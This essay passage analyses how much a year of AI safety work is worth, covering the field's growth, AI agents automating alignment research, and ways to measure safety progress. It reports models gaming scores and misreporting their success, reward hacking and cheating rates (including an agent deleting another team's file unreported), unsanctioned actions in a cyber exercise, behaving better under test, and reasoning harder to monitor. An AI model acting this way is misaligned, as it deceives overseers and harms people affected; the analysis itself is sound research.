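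Even if McAleese's worldwide list misses many people, the safety field is small compared with AI development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that 519,000 people in the United States worked on developing AI systems in March 2026, about 470 for every person on the list. Most of these developers build ordinary products rather than frontier models.

### From a grant to a working researcher

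Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, totaling hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from Coefficient Giving. Its technical safety team recently tripled in a year, and Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from four grantmakers to ten. Hazell still sees funders pass over promising projects for lack of staff. These figures are too rough to show how fast spending is growing, but they suggest that funders can take some time to find uses for their money.

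Some of the money pays for training. The fellowship programme MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had about 100 mentors for summer 2026. It received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. In autumn 2026, MATS moved to three intakes a year. If each is as large as the summer one, it will train about 360 people a year, compared with 446 over the previous four years.

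Fellows in the autumn intake receive $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing power, so providing both to 360 people for twelve weeks would cost about $13 million. Housing, travel and staff add to that, but the total is still small compared with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. The computing budget per fellow has nearly doubled since the summer, when it was $12,000 for the twelve weeks. Computing power is the quickest thing to buy, provided someone already has an experiment to run on it.

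MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but its earlier surveys suggest that this may include some people with looser ties to the field. In one alumni survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Among fellows who took part in a funded extension in spring 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Each survey reaches roughly 80% only when its two groups are added together. People who answer may also be doing better than those who don't, as MATS warns about its 2025 survey, in which 123 alumni chose to take part.

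Fellows do twelve weeks of research and can then apply for another 6–12 months of funding. Someone who applied by the June 2026 deadline and completes both stages will need a job in the second half of 2027 or a little later.

Finding that job can take many more months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, mostly with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One interviewee went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single opening, yet some positions stay empty for months. Several employers would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person.

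Getting from application to a permanent job can therefore take from under a year to a little over two years. Fellows do research along the way, but much of it is under close supervision. If transformative AI is a year away, delaying it by another year would have an extra benefit, because recruits already in training would have time to become useful.

### Too many applicants, too few supervisors

An estimated 2,000–2,500 people will finish fellowship programmes in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field. They can't all find full-time work in it. Kidd, who helps run MATS, estimates that the number of researchers working on safety grows by 25% a year, which would add about 275 people to a field of 1,100. Many fellows attend more than one programme, but even if each attended three, there would be far more graduates than new posts.

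The main reason seems to be a shortage of senior people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations with money to hire often had nobody to supervise new staff. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before supervision gets worse. Employers therefore choose people who can work almost alone from the start, which leaves juniors with few places to gain the experience employers want. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, January 2026) also reported a shortage of research managers and executives, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves.

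This shortage is of people whom others trust to set a research direction and who have time to supervise a team for years. But many people are apparently willing to supervise someone for twelve weeks. By Kidd's figures, applications to mentor at MATS grow by 50% a year, and the programme accepted only 27% of applicants for winter 2026.

A shortage of supervisors can make headcount grow faster than useful work. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors, and that each senior and each supervised junior does one unit of work a year. With 300 juniors, the field produces 400 units. A year later, headcount has grown by 25% to 500, but there are only 110 seniors, who can supervise 330 juniors, so the other 60 juniors have no supervisor. If those 60 produce nothing, useful work has grown by only 10%. If they produce half as much as the others, it has grown by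 17.5%.

But if employers hire only people they can supervise, the 60 extra juniors are not hired, and the shortage slows headcount growth. The interviews suggest that established organisations mostly do this. McAleese's figures for these organisations should therefore overstate effective growth less than a count that includes every fellow and independent researcher.

People also disagree about whether the newcomers work on the right problems. In the comments on Kidd's essay, one critic said that the typical MATS fellow had become a worse contributor with each recent cohort, and that half of the fellows could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentor ratings and coding test scores had risen. The critic replied that one would expect a lower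 acceptance rate if more people now apply as a route to prestigious jobs at AI companies.

They may both be right about the fellows, since Kidd agrees that the programme has moved from theory towards experiments. If safety mostly needs quick experiments on current models, the newer fellows contribute more than the older ones did. If it needs the long chains of theoretical work that Soares describes, headcount has been growing much faster than the part of the field that matters.

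Experience has the opposite effect. Suppose each researcher produces 10% more with every year in the field. If a group of 100 equally productive researchers hires 25 more with the same starting output, total output rises by 35% in the first year, although headcount rises by only 25%. If headcount keeps growing by 25% a year, output rises by 33% the next year and 32% the year after. The gap between output growth and headcount growth then slowly closes, because newcomers keep average experience from rising indefinitely. Experience therefore adds most to effective growth in the first few years after a wave of recruitment, or when recruitment slows and existing staff keep improving. Many safety researchers joined after 2022, so the field may now be in the first few years after such a wave.

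AI tools may increase the value of experience. The people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding agents than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. They expected employers to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If so, headcount could grow slowly while research output grows quickly, or hiring many juniors could add very little research.

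### A range for growth

The data support growth of roughly 20–40% a year since 2022 in full-time staff at organisations that specialise in AI safety. Growth could be below 20% only if the organisations that existed in 2022 have hired hardly anyone since, and above 40% only if McAleese's second list missed many more new posts than his first. Growth of 25–30% fits best because it agrees with Kidd's estimate for working researchers, McAleese's 2022 model and the doubling of his technical count. If each doubling of total effort is worth five percentage points, growth of 20–40% makes an extra year worth between 1.3 and 2.4 points.

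Safety research, broadly defined, has grown faster. The number of conference papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, but nobody has measured how much of this research reduces existential risk. Effective growth is less certain than headcount growth. It could be as low as 10% a year if most newcomers lack supervision, or above 40% for a few years if recent recruits improve quickly and headcount growth stays near the top of the range.

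## What better tools and AI researchers add to a year

Better AI changes how much each safety researcher can do in a year, which a count of staff doesn't measure. In later years, researchers can study models that more closely resemble transformative AI, and Nick Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once the transformative system itself exists. Later researchers have better interpretability tools and other software, such as Petri, an open-source program from 2025 that tests a model in simulated scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour. They can also hand some of their work to AI agents that plan, run and write up experiments.

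Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is very important to use AI for safety research because human researchers are "too scarce and slow". At each stage of development, someone has to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, and AI can do far more of that work than the few people available. But Carlsmith thinks time still matters when AI does most or all of the research. Suppose AI agents do as much safety research in a month as people do in ten. A developer that waits one month before building its next system gets ten months' worth of human work, which is too little if the system needs three years' worth. An extra year would provide ten years' worth.

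AI companies already use agents on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents in OpenAI's research organisation log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours that people work. In June 2026 they still logged less than people did. These figures don't measure the results of that effort.

### What AI researchers can do so far

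On a well-defined problem, the best models now choose experiments more efficiently than human specialists. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 recruited experts eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did the programming for everyone, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

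The best expert on each problem needed, on average, 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Leading models' efficiency in using computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every fourteen months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The slower trend may matter more for safety, since a model that reaches an expert's result sooner hasn't necessarily found anything the expert would have missed.

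Alignment problems rarely have scores as clear as those in this test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. They also used a model to check 540 final submissions for new ideas, and it found no major component missing from the existing literature. But the human experts produced none either, so the format may leave little room for invention.

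*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a human method, published too recently for either model to have seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, then wrote misleading accounts of their success.

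Newer models that were probably trained on the human paper still didn't match its results. They therefore seem to have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out, though the test covers only one invention.

Epoch's models had a score to improve, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' write-ups as conference submissions. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional chip time. They did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both write-ups, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats instead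 of changing the design, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The result may also be out of date, because Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Opus 4.8. On Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, and Opus 5.5 was nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8. Still, efficiency on scored problems may be a poor guide to the ability to recognise a dead end.

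### Experiments in automated alignment research

Researchers at Anthropic have also given alignment problems to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to work on how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the people and a larger one for the more capable AI. The agents had to train the larger model using the small model's unreliable answers. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the small model's performance and the larger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days and cost about $18,000.

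These methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Some other approaches mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. Researchers working with weak models in an early year may therefore keep methods that won't work on the decisive systems and drop some that would. Both mistakes are less likely in a late year.

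Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Teams of five agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and used public benchmarks to decide what to try next. The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to larger models.

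For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while each person cost $150. But the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

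In the trial that most resembles a developer's real task, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures in the study.

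All these agents worked toward measures that people had chosen. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now moving from finding and testing ideas to designing such measures. Agents seem less useful for that. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people direct research agents, finds that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas for new benchmarks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other people. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that.

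### The work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose some safety research would take people ten years. AI triples the speed of four-fifths of it, but the remaining fifth has to go at the old pace. The portion that AI speeds up then takes 2.7 years instead of eight, and the rest still takes two. The whole project takes 4.7 years, so it goes about 2.1 times as fast.

In general, if a share s of the work stays at the old pace and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the overall gain is

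1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

| Share that stays slow | AI makes the rest 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

The faster AI becomes, the more the gain depends on the share of work that stays slow. The experiments above don't measure that share, because their designers mostly picked problems on which agents could make quick progress.

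Computing takes up some of the time research needs. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. Some alignment failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them. They can avoid some runs by choosing experiments better, or do more at once with a bigger cluster. But a bigger cluster doesn't help much when they need one result before they can design the next experiment.

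AI may still speed up research steps that must be done in order, which extra staff cannot do. If the 25-year research projects that Soares imagines consist mostly of thinking, an AI that thinks much faster could finish them much sooner. It would save less time if those years are mostly spent waiting for experiments or for people to abandon a mistaken idea.

Other work stays slow because people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that problems with hard-to-check answers are more common in alignment than in capabilities research. A developer can usually test whether a model has become better at programming, but can't safely test whether it would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. The developer has to gather indirect evidence and interpret it.

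This also makes it harder to trust AI's own results. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them. Copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, so ten of their studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they might find out only after it has done irreversible harm.

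People therefore need to check the important results, which adds to the slow share. If checking raises that share from a fifth to a half, the gain in the example falls from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold. But researchers who hand well-defined problems to agents have more time for checking and for vaguer questions, which reduces the delay wherever extra people help.

A gain in research speed also reduces risk by less than its size suggests. Suppose each doubling of total effort cuts risk by five percentage points. An extra year then cuts risk by 1.6 points in a field growing by 25% a year. If AI makes research 2.1 times as productive and then stops improving, the first year after the change cuts risk by 3.1 points and the second by 2.6. The yearly reduction then falls back toward 1.6 points as total effort catches up with the faster pace. It stays higher in later years only if AI keeps getting better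 at safety research.

### When capabilities research speeds up too

The main objection to relying on a more productive late year is that the same tools speed up capabilities research, leaving less calendar time for safety. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the twofold speed-up in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

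Suppose transformative AI would arrive in 24 months if AI sped up neither capabilities nor safety research. If AI makes capabilities research 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate, transformative AI arrives in about 14 months. If AI also makes safety research 2.1 times as fast, 30 months' worth gets done in that time, which is more than the original 24. If it makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, 21 months' worth gets done. In either case, there are ten fewer months for any step that AI can't speed up.

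AI improves safety overall only if it speeds up safety research by a larger factor than capabilities research, and the kind of work involved gives little reason to expect that. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that AI needs much the same abilities to run alignment experiments as to do capabilities research, so both should be automated at about the same time. He thinks conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment should mean and how to measure it, will be harder to automate because progress is harder to verify. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

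Safety research could still gain more than capabilities research if it is mainly short of people and capabilities research is mainly short of computing power. An agent that costs a few dollars an hour would then help a small safety team more than a large company that already uses all its chips. This would require developers to give safety researchers early access to their best models and enough computing power to use them. The researchers would also need metrics that agents can't improve by cheating, and enough experienced people to check the results.

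But even if safety research falls behind capabilities research by default, a deliberate delay shortly before transformative AI could be worth more than it would be without AI researchers. Suppose a developer postpones its next system by twelve months and uses its existing models for safety research. With a 2.1-fold gain, that year provides almost 26 months' worth of work, however fast capabilities research would otherwise have gone. Carlsmith thinks the case for restraint is especially strong as AI approaches transformative power. An earlier delay, such as a chip shortage that slows all of AI, has less of this benefit because it also postpones the arrival of capable AI researchers.

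## Measuring how much alignment research achieves in a year

To express the value of a year of safety work in percentage points of risk, an estimator needs the rate of safety progress, which is the fraction of the remaining AI risk that one year's work removes. Suppose the risk is now 40%. If last year's work lowered it from 41%, the rate is about 2%, and another year like it would remove one point. If it was lowered from 50%, the rate is 20%, and another year would remove eight points. Formal models of how long to wait assume a rate instead of estimating one. None of the things researchers can count, from papers to instances of cheating, measures this rate.

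### Papers and benchmark scores

Publications are the easiest research output to count. Anthropic's *Research* page, for example, lists 50 posts from its alignment team and 35 from its interpretability team. But a paper that discovers a failure adds as much to the count as one that fixes a failure, even though it may raise people's estimates of the risk. With AI agents writing up experiments, the count could also double while understanding barely grows. Converting the count into a reduction in risk would require knowing how much risk a typical paper removes, which is what the count was supposed to help measure.

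Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that test for something like honesty or refusal to help with weapons, come closer to measuring alignment progress. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared scores on such benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore "safetywash" by presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

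Suppose a new model scores 75 on an honesty benchmark and its predecessor scored 60. If models as capable as the new one typically score 73, whatever safety training they had, safety research accounts for only about two of the fifteen points. The other thirteen may be real gains, since a model that knows more gives fewer false answers. But they would have come with the more capable model anyway, so they don't belong in an estimate of what a year of safety research adds. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should aim only at goals separable from general capability.

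The link between the two was still unclear in January 2026, when Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They thought this was partly because most evaluations cover only one kind of input or threat. Newer tests are at least harder to game. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into coding tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

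Correcting for capability also requires measuring it well, which is becoming harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make this point about the abilities that matter for AI research.

### How often models misbehave

Rates of bad behaviour look more like the fraction an estimator needs, because they can fall by half or to zero. Some have fallen fast. Anthropic trains its models to follow a constitution, a document that describes how they should behave. Outside researchers tested the models against it and found that violation rates fell from about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% for Sonnet 4.6, the equivalent of three halvings in about nine months.

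Part of that fall reflects a change in the training target, because Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had no special training on the constitution. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers never trained them to follow Anthropic's document, had violation rates of 15% and 12.4%. The test therefore measures how well a company can train a model to follow written rules in situations that testers think of, whereas catastrophic risk depends more on situations nobody anticipated.

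Tests of cheating show a less regular pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises and counted how often they tried a shortcut outside the task's limits. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs each were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many runs, chance can move each figure by about three points, so AISI's results show no clear difference between these three successive OpenAI models. METR's results suggest that cheating got worse. The news site Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before.

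AISI thinks developers can influence how often models cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, and that raw capability alone doesn't explain it.

Gray Swan's results, published in December 2026, support that. Its test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose, covers 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. Some of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами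 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ by a factor of more than sixty among capable models released around the same time, so some developers evidently know how to prevent most of this cheating. But the spread makes it hard to measure a yearly trend. The two Gemini 4 models came out within a week of each other, and one cheats more than twice as often as the other. A comparison of this year's models with last year's could show the rate halving or doubling, depending on the models chosen.

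The measured rate also depends on how carefully testers look for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a public set of cybersecurity problems. When models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report of test results published with the model, gave a near-perfect score without any audit for cheating. These figures cover different models and conditions, but a hundredfold range could easily produce a false trend. Testers also can't rely on asking the models, which described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time in UK AISI's experiments.

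Most tests also observe one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on more than 20,000 agents, in which those that rarely cheat alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model with a very low rate in Gray Swan's test might therefore have a much higher one in the large teams that companies now use.

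Even for serious incidents, the rate can change enormously depending on what is counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of 481 million transcripts that found four break-ins to outside systems, or fewer than one per 100 million transcripts, and nothing else as serious. The 21% comes from a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards, whereas about 98% of the scanned transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Neither figure predicts how often a much more capable model would do something irreversible when it had the chance.

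### What outside reviewers conclude

A reviewer can weigh all this evidence to judge the risk from a developer's current models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In March, METR (2026) accepted the same rating for Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that the model might behave better when it recognised a test and that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some misbehaviour.

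By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", although the company thought the evidence could still support "very low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and to a lesser extent because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

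Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Neither limitation is a reason to think the main finding is too pessimistic.

If today's models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, a low risk rating for them is almost no evidence of how much alignment research has reduced the risk from transformative AI, which will not have those limits. The protection from limited capability may already be weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

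Without a year of alignment work, the risk might have risen further, so the higher rating doesn't show that the work achieved nothing. METR's reviewers judge only the risk from a model. To measure the rate of safety progress, they would also have to judge the risk the same model would have posed with last year's safety methods.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability could in principle give a more direct measure. If researchers could reliably see what a model was planning, they could count the harmful plans they caught before the model acted. But the teams at two leading companies have changed their goals, which makes it hard to compare results from year to year.

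Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6–18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

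Years of work would probably appear to have removed little risk if we measured progress towards the old goal, but would look more impressive if we counted useful tools. Counting tools seems fairer to the people doing the work, but a tool that helps investigate today's incidents may not work on a system that is trying to hide something.

The teams also need better tools partly because an older way of monitoring models, reading the reasoning they write out before acting, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the gain from reading models' internal activity therefore only replaces protection that developers are losing.

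### Expert judgement

Without a good measure, even AI companies rely on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The models had come close to the maximum score on most of its tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

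Optimists about alignment argue that AI has improved gradually enough for developers to learn from each failure. On that view, the field makes progress through incidents like the recent ones, and a year with many small failures could remove a lot of risk. The argument depends on failures staying small enough to survive and on developers learning something about the next model when they fix the current one.

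Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is much less confident that anyone can measure how much alignment research achieves. There are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, its training may have taught the models to game them. Cotra also thinks that people can't confidently put a limit on the risk even over the next few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable.

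Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, suggests that people's opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard they think alignment is. If alignment is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's approaches, care and competent execution help a lot. If it is well beyond them, the outlook is "rather grim for everyone".

Someone who is unsure which of these is true can't just average the two rates of progress. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be tractable or very hard. If it is tractable, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and each year's work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. If it is very hard, the risk is 80%, and each year's work removes a hundredth. The first year's work cuts the risk by 4 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second, or 2.4 on average. Overall risk is 50%, so the rate of safety progress is 4.8%. This is less than half the 10.5% that comes from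 averaging the two rates, because most of the risk lies in the case where research makes little difference. The second year removes only 2.0 points, because more of the remaining risk comes from the hard case. This uncertainty therefore makes the risk curve more front-loaded, even though the rate is constant in each case.

### Progress against a moving target

Misbehaviour can become rarer while the total harm it causes grows. Suppose the share of tasks in which models misbehave halves every year, but the average harm per incident triples because models are more capable and have more access. Expected harm per task then rises by 50% a year (½ × 3 = 1.5).

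| Year | Incidents per 100 tasks | Harm per incident | Expected harm per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 81 | 40.5 |

After four years, models misbehave a sixteenth as often, but the expected harm per task is five times as high. If people also give the models twice as many tasks each year, total expected harm triples annually.

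The research in this example reduces harm, even though expected harm still rises by 50% a year across successive models. If the incident rate had stayed at 8 in 100, expected harm in the fourth year would have been 648 instead of 40.5. Each year's research halves the harm that a model of given capability would do. If the year-4 model arrived in year 5 instead, after another year of research, expected harm would be about 20. That 50% reduction is the relevant figure for valuing a delay.

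The example assumes that methods developed on one model work equally well on a stronger one, but they may not. Suppose people can reliably check AI work that would take an expert two hours, and that this limit doubles each year. Models start with four-hour tasks, and that length triples each year. After three years, people can check 16-hour tasks but models do 108-hour tasks, so the gap has grown from two hours to 92 even though the checking limit has increased eightfold.

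If the 108-hour system is the one that transforms the world, and people are safe only if they can check all its work, then the first two extra years remove no risk, because they raise the limit only to 32 hours and then 64. A third year raises it to 128 hours and makes the system safe. All of the risk reduction therefore comes in the third year, even though the method improves steadily. If partial checking helps, the benefit is spread more evenly across the years.

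There is little real data on how fast harm per incident is growing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model graded 121 of them as severe, meaning they involved irreversible or critical harm. But nobody has verified the reports, and they don't include a count of tasks that went well. Any such collection also lacks the harm that matters most here, existential catastrophe, because no AI has yet caused one.

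### What a usable measure would need

Researchers must first separate the effect of better methods from the effect of different models. They could keep a fixed copy of the safety methods available at the end of each year, then apply old and new methods to both old and new models. The hypothetical figures below show how often models would still misbehave in each case.

| Safety methods | 2025 model | 2026 model |
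|---|---|---|
| Methods from 2025 | 8% | 12% |
| Methods from 2026 | 3% | 6% |

Misbehaviour falls from 8% to 6%, or by a quarter, when each year's model is paired with that year's safety methods. On the 2026 model alone, the new methods cut misbehaviour from 12% to 6%, so the year's research halved it. The old methods also do worse on the new model than on the old one, 12% against 8%, which shows how quickly protection goes out of date. Outsiders could not run this test alone, because many safety methods are part of training and only the developer can train the same model twice. The test would take a lot of computing power at the frontier, though smaller models might be enough to start with.

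The test problems would have to stay fixed and secret. If researchers choose them after seeing what their methods can solve, the measured rate will be too high. One team could plant failures in a model, such as a hidden goal or a habit of concealing mistakes, and another could try to find and remove them without knowing what they were. Detectable loopholes like Efroni's would make the scoring depend less on how hard an auditor looks. Some problems should involve teams of agents and long tasks, and the score should give more weight to more harmful failures.

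Companies already set goals in advance sometimes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October 2026. That is a real result against a stated deadline, but the goal concerns misuse by people rather than alignment, Anthropic judged its own success, and "moderate confidence" is too vague to score.

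Forecasts with probabilities would be more informative. Before a developer tests a new model, researchers could state how likely each existing method is to keep a given failure below, say, 1%. If events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time across several generations of models, they can predict to some extent how methods carry over to stronger systems. If their forecasts fail whenever capability jumps, people should put little trust in anyone's estimate of the rate of safety progress for transformative AI. Developers would have to publish enough of their evidence for outsiders to check the forecasts' accuracy, as Cotra recommends for investigations of risk in general.

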